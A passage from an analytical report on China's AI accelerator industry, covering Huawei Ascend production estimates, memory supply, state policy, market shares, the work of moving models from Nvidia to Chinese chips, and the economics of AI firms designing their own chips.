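CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to replace this supply. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs that year if it had enough memory for every die SMIC could produce.

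Huawei found a partial way around the shortage. Its 950PR chip probably uses a cheaper, slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities, which would explain why the chip has half the bandwidth of the 910C.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
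| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative. But Reuters' sources also said that Chinese chipmakers increasingly relied on gray-market HBM, typically at several times the price paid elsewhere. The Samsung stock should run out during 2026, so Huawei will need far more Chinese memory in 2027 just to keep its output of HBM-based chips steady.

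### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, and outside estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The table covers all Ascend models except where noted.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | | |
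| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with Chinese HBM alone | |
| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire's high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |
| Huawei's reported plan | | 1.5 million | |

The estimates for 2025 differ partly in how they treat foreign parts. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 counts every Ascend chip that Huawei could assemble, including those with TSMC dies and Samsung memory. The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips that China could make in its own factories.

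The Council on Foreign Relations published McGuire's estimates to test whether Huawei could rival Nvidia, which helps explain their wide range. His median case follows the high end of the public estimates, and his high case doubles that figure. McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That is close to the firm's 2026 forecast for chips made with only Chinese memory, so he may have confused the two years.

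The 2026 estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about memory. SemiAnalysis assumed no smuggling and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, so it expected production to fall. Epoch AI includes both smuggled and slower memory. Its total matches the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal, but Huawei may not meet that sales plan.

Shipments in the first half of 2026 favor the higher estimates. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 more in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year.

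The 1.5 million chips would equal about 880,000 H100s. The estimates Tang and Tran cited imply far fewer, under half a million H200-class chips. But even 880,000 is less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. McGuire's high case also puts Huawei at 4 percent, so Huawei is far behind Nvidia on any of these estimates.

McGuire's forecasts for 2027 look optimistic unless Huawei keeps getting foreign memory. Two million 950s would equal about 1 million H100s, a level Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to reach with Chinese HBM alone until 2028. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, its first chip more powerful than the H200, at the end of 2027.

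### The Horinger data center

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a November Epoch AI analysis (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

Cottier and Bye counted and measured the buildings' cooling units in satellite images, which indicate how much heat the equipment inside can give off. They identified four buildings suited to AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapor and the blur of moving fans helped show which ones were running. One of the four was not yet in use.

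To estimate which chips were inside, they assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the models it was selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because the satellite images cannot show the chips. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

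Two other Chinese sites, at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia and Wuhu in eastern China, could match or slightly exceed Horinger in size. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger held about 11 percent of all 910Cs sold, so Huawei's customers have spread most of their chips across smaller or less visible sites.

### How the state steers demand

Beijing has the most control over data centers it funds. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

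A larger program followed in 2026. Gao reports that the government plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centers over five years and to have Chinese companies supply at least 80 percent of core technologies such as chips. This gives domestic chipmakers a large market even if private firms prefer Nvidia.

Private firms face both pressure and incentives to use Chinese chips. Regulators told them to avoid the H20, and officials who approved H200 imports in 2026 wanted Chinese chips to handle inference. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers using domestic chips. The full discount would offset most of CloudMatrix's disadvantage in electricity costs, since 2.4 times the electricity at half the price costs 1.2 times as much.

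The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had also begun to intervene in how SMIC divided its output among customers, giving Huawei priority. That would leave less capacity for Cambricon and other chip designers that depend on SMIC's factories.

Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, so in the short run these policies mostly lengthen the queue for Chinese chips and raise prices. Over several years, guaranteed demand could increase supply by making it safer for SMIC and CXMT to invest in new plants.

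### Who is buying

According to IDC, Nvidia still had the largest share of China's data center accelerator market in the first half of 2026. IDC reported the unit figures for Nvidia and Huawei, and the rest are calculated from market shares.

| Maker | Share | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
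| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | About 380,000 |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier to 678,000, which is still surprisingly high because its licensed H20 sales had almost stopped and very few H200s had reached China. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included the B200 and B300. Many of the chips may have been weaker graphics cards that needed no license, and some may have been smuggled. The shares therefore compare the number of chips each company sold, not the computing power it supplied.

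Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. IDC's figures do not support his claim for the first half of the year, though Huawei may have pulled ahead after June.

Buyers' preferences also depend on the task. Li (2026) reported in July that Chinese chips had more than half the market, but that Nvidia's remained the first choice for training the most advanced models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the domestic share to go much higher. If Nvidia's shipments kept falling, this could happen without any increase in Chinese production.

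ByteDance buys from several Chinese suppliers. Huawei is the largest, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, according to Reuters' sources. Iluvatar raised its planned deliveries to ByteDance for 2026 from 50,000 chips to 100,000, partly by giving up chips it had meant to use itself. Most of these were for inference, to serve Doubao's growing number of users.

The largest reported order for a single site comes from DeepSeek, which plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Together they would provide as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, which matches all the chips running at Horinger, and would cost about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) at the September price. The order is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make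 in 2026, so much of the cluster will probably have to wait until 2027 unless Huawei puts DeepSeek ahead of nearly all its other customers.

Ordinary companies are moving more gradually, according to the July survey of executives' chip budgets. Gao reports that many of those surveyed were evaluating Hygon and Cambricon chips. Four in five said their infrastructure spending was already over budget, mostly because of AI projects. The survey took place before the price increases that Reuters reported in September.

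Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling the chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei does rent them to foreign customers. Its Ascend 950 cloud service opened to overseas users on November 30, two months after it went on sale in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The 950DT cluster that started work in a southern coastal city in November also serves customers abroad. Its 1-billion-yuan budget would buy at most 4,000 chips at the September price.

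## Moving models from Nvidia to Chinese chips

A firm that buys Ascend chips cannot run its Nvidia programs on them unchanged. Its engineers have to adapt the software, check that the model still gives the right answers, and make it run fast enough to justify the purchase. According to Tom's Hardware, the industry expected in 2025 that a first move would take three months. The move would also need extensive help from hardware engineers, the site said, though later ones would be easier.

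How hard it is to move a model from Nvidia to Chinese chips depends on what the firm uses the chips for. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then refines the pretrained model with far less data. Companies and newspapers often fail to distinguish pretraining, post-training and inference (running the trained model), so a model described as "running on Huawei chips" may have been trained entirely on Nvidia chips.

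### Rewriting the low-level routines

Developers write most of a model's code in PyTorch, a framework that works with many kinds of chips. PyTorch calls kernels, small programs that carry out a single operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels for Nvidia chips use CUDA, while kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN. Huawei already supplies kernels for common operations, so code that relies on them needs few changes. But developers of leading models write many kernels of their own to make new designs run fast, and someone has to rewrite those for Ascend.

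An Ascend processor has one kind of unit for multiplying matrices and another for most other arithmetic. *CANN Bench* (2026) explains that the programmer has to cut the data into tiles that fit in the chip's small internal memory and schedule the work so that both kinds of unit stay busy. A complete Ascend routine also needs a separate program that runs on the server's ordinary processor and plans how to divide and move the data.

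AI coding tools have been less help with Ascend chips than with CUDA because their training data included few public examples of Ascend code. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) cites tests in which AI models wrote a working CUDA kernel on the first attempt 44 to 53 percent of the time, but a working Ascend kernel at most 2.1 percent of the time. In *AgenticCANN* (2026), giving models structured knowledge of the hardware raised the share of workable kernels from 57 to 86 percent, though only for simple operations that process each number separately.

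Training needs more of these kernels than inference does, because after running the model forward, the chip must also work backward through every layer to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward kernels are often harder to write. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes one such kernel, used in training DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. V4-Pro uses sparse attention, in which each token draws on only selected parts of the preceding text. The backward kernel for sparse attention took 17 percent of all computing time, more than any other kernel, but the chip's arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that time. Most of the rest was spent collecting scattered data.

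Each new model family also includes designs that need new kernels. A team serving a finished model can write these kernels once, but a team developing a new model may want to try dozens of designs, and it cannot compare them fairly until each has a reasonably fast kernel.

### Matching number formats

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models store most of their parameters as 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C cannot use directly in calculations. To serve R1 on that chip, Huawei converted the parameters to 8-bit integers.

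The two formats round differently. If a group of numbers includes 127 and 0.4, an integer format that runs from −127 to 127 stores 127 exactly but rounds 0.4 to 0. A typical 8-bit floating-point format stores them as 128 and about 0.41. Engineers limit the integer format's rounding errors by giving each group of numbers its own scale.

Inference usually tolerates this rounding. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that, in Huawei's tests, the converted R1 was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. Training tolerates it less well because training adds millions of tiny corrections to each parameter, and a format that rounds them to zero stops the model from learning. A firm can train on the 910C with 16-bit numbers instead, but it loses the extra speed that DeepSeek got from training V3 partly in 8-bit floating point.

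DeepSeek has since adapted its models to the chips. When it released V3.1 in August 2025, it said it had chosen the model's number format, UE8M0 FP8, for the next generation of Chinese chips, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). In this format, the scale for each group of numbers is always a power of two, so applying it takes little computation. Huawei's Ascend 950 can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, which makes it easier to adapt models to the newer chips.

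### Checking that the results agree

Two working chips can give different results for the same calculation because they add numbers in different orders and round after each step. If a chip rounded to a whole number each time, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 1,000, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 1,000 would come to 1,001. Real chips round much more finely, but they add billions of numbers. Engineers therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept for each kernel, and then test the whole model.

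Some errors make a model's output wrong without crashing it. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), by Zheng Yu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, describes moving two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash to a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. In one version, Huawei's software merged several streams of data where one group of chips passed its results to the next, so the model kept running but produced incorrect text. After Yu fixed this and other faults, the model matched or beat its reference scores on two benchmarks.

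A team can find such errors in inference by giving the model the same questions on both kinds of chips and comparing the answers. In training, a small error changes the model slightly at every step and may not show for weeks. The most convincing test is to train the same model on Nvidia chips and compare the two runs, but a firm with enough Nvidia chips to do that has less reason to switch to Chinese ones.

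### Splitting the model across chips

Training also takes far more memory than inference. For each parameter, a typical setup stores the parameter itself, the latest correction to it, a more precise copy of it and two running averages of past corrections, which together take 16 bytes. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would therefore need about 26 terabytes, the entire memory of 200 Ascend 910Cs. The same model stored at 8 bits per parameter for inference would fit on 13, with little room left for users' conversations.

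Spreading a model over more chips requires more communication between them. When the Shenzhen team first trained V4-Pro with publicly available settings, the chips spent 52 percent of their working time exchanging data. They spent only about a seventh of that time sending tokens to experts, the task for which CloudMatrix's fast network is especially useful. They spent most of the rest combining partial results and passing data between chips that held successive layers.

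The team reduced the delay by splitting the attention layers across fewer processors and doing other calculations while data was in transit. It also moved some of the stored averages to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched each batch shortly before the chips needed it. These changes and faster kernels raised utilization from 11.7 to 34.2 percent. Utilization here means the share of a chip's peak speed used for the model's necessary arithmetic.

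### Keeping a large cluster running

Because a single failed chip can stall a large training run, engineers regularly save the model's state so they can restart from the last copy. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days from all causes, not only faulty chips. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 6,000 chips would stop about every eight and a half hours. If each stop took an hour of restarting and repeated work, the cluster would lose about 12 percent of its time. If it stopped three times as often, it would lose about 36 percent.

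An inference service suffers less from the same fault. If a group of 16 chips fails, the provider can send its users to other groups while the failed one restarts. Yu's server crashed intermittently under sustained load, and he recommends a program that detects crashes and restarts the service automatically. Such crashes are tolerable when running a batch of test questions, but would ruin a training run on thousands of chips if they happened every few hours. Inference loses some of this advantage when the groups are very large, because one fault can affect many more users.

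### What Huawei achieved in pretraining

The most detailed public evidence on pretraining with Ascend chips comes from Huawei itself. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The company's Pangu team first designed the model to suit the hardware, using simulations to compare about 10,000 combinations of depth, width and number of experts. It chose a width of 7,680 partly because the chip multiplies matrices in 16-by-16 blocks and 7,680 is divisible by 16.

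The team then improved the training system in several rounds. In the original version, the chips were idle 19 percent of the time while they waited for work from other chips in the line. A better schedule cut this to 10.5 percent. The team also kept more communication within servers, where the links are faster, and recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them.

| | Before | After |
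|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips | About 4,000 | About 6,000 |
| Utilization | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| Tokens per second | 610,000 | 1.46 million |
| Tokens per second per chip (calculated) | About 150 | About 240 |

By May 2025, Huawei could pretrain a large model on its own chips. At the final speed, the cluster could process 15 trillion tokens in about four months. Huawei says the finished model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1.

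Huawei's 6,000 chips did roughly the work of 1,000 Nvidia H800s. This estimate uses DeepSeek's V3 for comparison, since Huawei's model and V3 need similar arithmetic for each token. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and its reported H800-hours imply about 1,500 tokens per second per chip. The comparison is rough and predates the Ascend 950. Utilization alone can mislead, because 30 percent of a slow chip's peak is much less work than 30 percent of a fast chip's.

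Some of the improvements carried over to another Huawei model. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35 percent increase in utilization over the earlier setup. This smaller model also needed less memory, so the team could leave out some of the workarounds. In July 2025 an anonymous analysis alleged that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which would mean that part of its pretraining took place elsewhere. Huawei denied the allegation.

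### What the chips achieve in inference

Inference on Ascend was competitive earlier. In June 2025, engineers at Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow reported serving R1 on CloudMatrix 384. Each 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second, or generated 1,943 answer tokens per second with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. When they lowered the limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second because each chip could serve fewer users at once.

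The engineers compared these results with published ones for the H100 and H800 by dividing throughput by each chip's peak arithmetic speed. Ascend scored higher on this measure, which shows that the software used the chip well. A 910C may still have lower throughput than an H100, because dividing by peak speed favors chips with a lower peak.

Two months later, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reported 2,400 tokens per second per chip, also at 50 milliseconds per token. The test used 144 chips, each serving 120 users at once. The setups differ, so better software may not explain all of the 24 percent increase.

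These results come from the engineers who know the hardware best. Yu had much more trouble in 2026. He had to make 12 changes to Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, before his two versions of V4-Flash worked properly. He also switched off several features meant to increase speed because they caused errors or crashes.

According to TrendForce, Chinese chipmakers announced support for V4 on the day DeepSeek released it in April 2026, which only Nvidia had done for earlier models. Yu's account from July suggests that such support does not cover every use, because his image-reading version of V4 combined features that Huawei's software had not handled together before.

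### DeepSeek

DeepSeek has gone further than any other leading developer in adapting its models to Huawei's chips, after an unsuccessful start. In 2025 Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help it train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported that the work ran into unstable hardware, software problems and slow communication between chips, and that R2's release was repeatedly delayed. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. It is unclear whether the failed runs were pretraining or later training.

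The hardware used to pretrain V4 is also uncertain. The newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* says that DeepSeek's technical paper does not explicitly name the hardware, but that it was almost certainly Nvidia's. An American official's allegation that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips also suggests Nvidia hardware but remains unproven.

In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported, citing a post by the Shenzhen government, that Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions had further trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. They used the weights DeepSeek had published. DeepSeek was not among the organizations that did the work, so the news does not show that it had succeeded where it had failed before.

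They updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, which demands a lot of memory and communication. The training was meant to improve the model at operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling deliveries. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.2 to 77.3 percent. The run lasted more than 1,500 steps without a skipped step or an invalid number, according to 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026). At the final speed of 27 seconds a step, 1,500 steps would take about 11 hours. The run shows that the software works at this scale, but not that it could run for the months that pretraining takes.

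DeepSeek's own progress is clearest in inference. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries and of TileLang on September 30. TileLang is a language that lets programmers write a kernel without specifying every detail for one chip. On December 1, DeepSeek published the code that runs V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips for its customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek uses this code in production.

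凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for the service on the Ascend 950DT:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average length of a request | 98,440 tokens |
| Typical wait for the first token of the answer | 277 milliseconds |
| Speed of the answer for one user | 137.9 tokens per second |
| Prompt tokens processed per chip per second, excluding stored ones | 26,030 |
| Share of prompt tokens already stored from earlier requests | 97.2% |
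| Revenue per chip per hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan |

The wait is short largely because the system reuses its stored work on earlier tokens when a user continues a long conversation, so it processes only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. A user who submitted a new 98,000-token document would wait longer.

The revenue figure suggests that Huawei's chips can be a good investment even at their inflated prices. A 950DT that earned 117.9 yuan every hour would bring in its September price of 250,000 yuan in about three months, before the cost of servers, electricity and staff. But Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that DeepSeek's figures cover only two hours on one day. Chips would earn less per hour when demand is lower.

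### Zhipu, iFlytek and Ant

In January 2026, Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, a model that generates pictures, entirely on Huawei's Ascend servers. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as V4-Pro.

GLM-5, the much larger language model that Zhipu released the following month, does not count as trained wholly on Chinese hardware, though some reports said it was. Zhipu said in its announcement that GLM-5 used chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers for inference. The Shenzhen team, which had good reason to mention any Chinese precedent, cites GLM-5 among projects whose later training relied on software for Nvidia's or Google's chips.

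iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, has made the broadest claim. It has been on the Entity List since 2019 and says it trains its Spark language models entirely on Chinese computing systems, which it developed with Huawei. This covers pretraining as well as later training. Spark X1.5, released in November 2025, has 293 billion parameters. iFlytek's models show that a firm can keep developing on Ascend for years, but they have not been among China's most capable.

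Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, reported in March 2025 that it had cut the cost of pretraining by about 20 percent by using weaker chips. It trained Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, on a mixture of chips it did not name, some with the same specifications as Nvidia's A100 and H800. Bloomberg reported that the mixture included chips from Huawei and Alibaba. Ling-Plus is evidence that a firm can pretrain a model on mixed hardware. It does not show that a firm can do without Nvidia, though many headlines presented it as a move away from the company.

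### Tencent and ByteDance

Neither Tencent nor ByteDance has announced a leading language model trained wholly on Chinese chips. Both use such chips for inference.

On Tencent's November 2026 earnings call, Martin Lau said that Chinese suppliers could fully support the company's inference because its models were so efficient, Yicai reported. James Mitchell gave Hy4 flash as an example and said Chinese chips now produced far more tokens than Tencent had imagined a year before. Tencent had just lost access to chips abroad and had reason to reassure investors, but Lau also said on the call that training would suffer. That makes his optimism about inference more credible, at least for small, efficient models.

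By June 2026, ByteDance had divided its work in a similar way. It was turning to Chinese chips for inference while training Doubao on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). ByteDance's large recommendation, advertising and search services also bring chipmakers big orders and regularly expose faults in their software. Fixing those faults should improve the software for other customers too.

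The table shows what each firm is known to have done on Chinese chips by early December 2026.

| Firm | Pretraining | Later training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No confirmed model | V4-Pro, by outside researchers | V4.1 Flash |
| Zhipu | GLM-Image | GLM-Image | GLM-5 |
| iFlytek | Spark models | Spark models | Spark models |
| Ant | Ling-Plus, on mixed hardware | Unclear | Unclear |
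| Tencent | None announced | None announced | Hy4 flash and similar models |
| ByteDance | None announced | None announced | Several services |

### Whether training will follow inference

Optimists expect the move to continue from inference to training. Inference customers care mostly about the price, speed and reliability of each answer, so Chinese chips can win their business before they match Nvidia's in large clusters. Huxiu's *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (2026) argues that the revenue then pays for better chips and software. Shan and Patel think DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. They call Huawei's software already mature, a judgment that fits DeepSeek's results better than Yu's.

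But some inference still runs on Nvidia chips. According to IDC, Nvidia was still the largest single supplier in early 2026, and firms have no reason to switch off the H20s they own. Limited supply and software problems have both slowed the move. When DeepSeek launched V4-Pro, it said that a shortage of high-end compute limited the service and that prices would fall once Ascend 950 systems were available in large numbers.

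Moving inference to Chinese chips also helps firms train models, because it frees their Nvidia chips for training. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权* (2026) cites analysts who expect firms to serve users on Ascend and reserve their Nvidia chips for developing new models. A firm that replaces 1,000 H800s in its chatbot service with Huawei chips can use those H800s for training instead. Counting only the models trained on Chinese chips therefore understates the chips' value to AI developers.

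For training frontier models, though, the evidence still suggests that Chinese firms depend on Nvidia. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) notes that no developer of a Chinese model with more than 2 trillion parameters has said it used Chinese chips for training. Those models include Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Other evidence is that Tencent expects a delay now that it can rent fewer Nvidia chips, and that Chinese officials reserved the scarce H200s for training.

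DeepSeek may provide the first real test of large-scale training on Chinese chips. The Information reported in September that DeepSeek was training a 2-trillion-parameter model, planned an 8-trillion-parameter one, and would rely on Chinese chips for future training. The report gave no details of how or when. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install would have ample arithmetic power for this. Even at a third of the efficiency DeepSeek got from its H800s, they could repeat V3's training in about four days. It is much less certain that DeepSeek can keep that many chips working together for months, which nobody has publicly shown on Ascend.

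## Chips designed by the AI firms themselves

Alibaba and Baidu each control a company that designs accelerators, which gives them an alternative to waiting in line for Ascend chips and paying Huawei's prices. ByteDance is also developing chips, while Tencent relies mostly on outside designers.

### Why a large buyer designs its own chip

AI firms design their own chips mainly to improve their supply. A firm with its own design can order directly from a factory instead of waiting for Huawei, a competitor in cloud services, to decide which customers come first. The factory can still favor other customers, so supply is not guaranteed. Alibaba had particular reason to design its own chips after Washington approved only about 8 percent of the American chips it reportedly sought.

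A firm can also fit the chip to its own work. Huawei has to satisfy many customers, but a firm that only wants to serve finished models can leave out circuits needed mainly for training and use the space for something else. Its model developers can also choose number formats that the chip handles well.

Cost is the third reason, though it applies only at high volume. Alibaba aims to have 20 gigawatts of cloud data centers by 2032, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026). At 1.5 kilowatts each, the figure used earlier for an H100, that would power about 13 million accelerators, although some of the capacity will go to ordinary servers.

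### How many chips it takes to break even

Suppose a firm spends $500 million to design a chip and write its software, and $6,000 to make each one, including memory and packaging. Both figures are assumptions. Suppose also that it could buy an equally good chip for $12,000, roughly the September 2026 price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

Break-even volume = design cost ÷ (purchase price − production cost) = $500 million ÷ $6,000 ≈ 83,000 chips

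| | 50,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design cost per chip | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Production cost per chip | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Full cost per chip | $16,000 | $7,000 |
| Cost of the whole program | $800 million | $3.5 billion |
| Cost of buying chips instead | $600 million | $6 billion |
| Result | Loses $200 million | Saves $2.5 billion |

An order of 50,000 chips is large in China. ByteDance reportedly planned to buy at least that many from Iluvatar CoreX, and Chen (2026) wrote in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* that the deal could be one of the domestic industry's most significant commercial wins yet. Under these assumptions, however, an AI firm that designed its own chip would not recover the design cost by making only 50,000 of them.

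The break-even volume also depends on the chip's performance. If each chip did only 70 percent of the work of the one it replaced, it would save $8,400 in purchases instead of $12,000, and the break-even volume would rise to about 208,000 chips. The firm also has to pay for a new design every year or two to keep up. Selling to outside customers spreads these costs over more chips, which helps explain why Alibaba and Baidu do it.

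If the firm can't buy enough chips at any reasonable price, it may accept a loss of $4,000 on each chip it makes, because it would otherwise have to turn customers away.

### What the designer still needs from others

A finished chip design is a set of files. To turn it into chips, an AI firm, like Huawei, needs a factory to make the dies, a memory maker and a packaging plant. The plant mounts the dies and memory on a substrate, the small board that connects them to the rest of the server.

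Substrates were also scarce in 2026. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Huawei's chip unit, Hygon and the large packaging companies were all competing for them. ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030. That seems too high for substrates alone, because even at 1,000 yuan each it would buy 100 million a year, while all suppliers together shipped about 2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. The figure may include finished chips.

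Software is the other large expense. A new chip needs its own equivalent of CUDA, and the designer has to maintain it without a community of programmers as large as Nvidia's. In July 2026 T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, published the source code of its chip software (Wang 2026, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*). Customers can now fix faults and adapt their models without waiting for T-Head's engineers.

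### Alibaba's T-Head

T-Head has the largest of these programs. It shipped about 140,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, based on IDC's market shares. Its best chip in wide use is the Zhenwu M890. *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026) reports that supernodes built on the M890 are in large-scale commercial use and can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

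T-Head says its Zhenwu chips have served more than 650 companies, in fields from finance to self-driving cars. Many probably rent the chips through Alibaba's cloud, so the number of customers is a poor guide to the number of chips. The chips also support Moonshot's Kimi K3, but this doesn't prove that Moonshot is a customer, because anyone can download the model's weights. The evidence of outside interest is clearer for MiniMax, whose new M4 model works on M890 supernodes as well as on Huawei's 950DT, according to a December 6 report by Yicai.

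The next chip, the V900, is for both training and inference. T-Head unveiled it in September and claims three times the performance of the M890. It has 216 gigabytes of memory and links that run at 1,200 gigabytes per second. T-Head says a single cluster could hold 500,000 accelerators. At its early 2026 pace, the company would need almost two years to ship that many.

Mass production and sales of the V900 should begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in August that T-Head's second-generation chip would begin tape-out in the second half of 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production*, 2026). Tape-out is the step at which a designer sends the final files to the factory. If Wu meant the V900, the schedule is tight, because a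 factory usually takes several months to return the first samples, and a serious fault would mean another round of samples.

Alibaba is putting more money into T-Head, its wholly owned chip unit. *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026) reports that Alibaba tripled T-Head's capital in June, the unit's first capital injection in more than three years. T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong stock listing on September 11. Alibaba expects to keep control, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026).

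### Baidu's Kunlun

Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, began as an internal unit in 2012. It shipped about 80,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, based on IDC's market-share figures. Its newest chip, the M100, is for large-scale inference. Baidu first showed the M100 in July, so those 80,000 were probably older models.

Kunlunxin said on November 12 that its M100 chip was on the market, according to EconoTimes' *Baidu Plans Kunlunxin M300 for 2027, N-Architecture Chips by 2028* (2026). Four days later, however, Baidu told investors that it expected the M100 to be ready for mass production by the end of the year (Yicai's *百度昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026)). The statement to investors is safer to rely on, though Kunlunxin may have been taking orders or selling early units. Kunlunxin plans to follow the M100 with the M300 in 2027 and several chips based on a new design by 2028.

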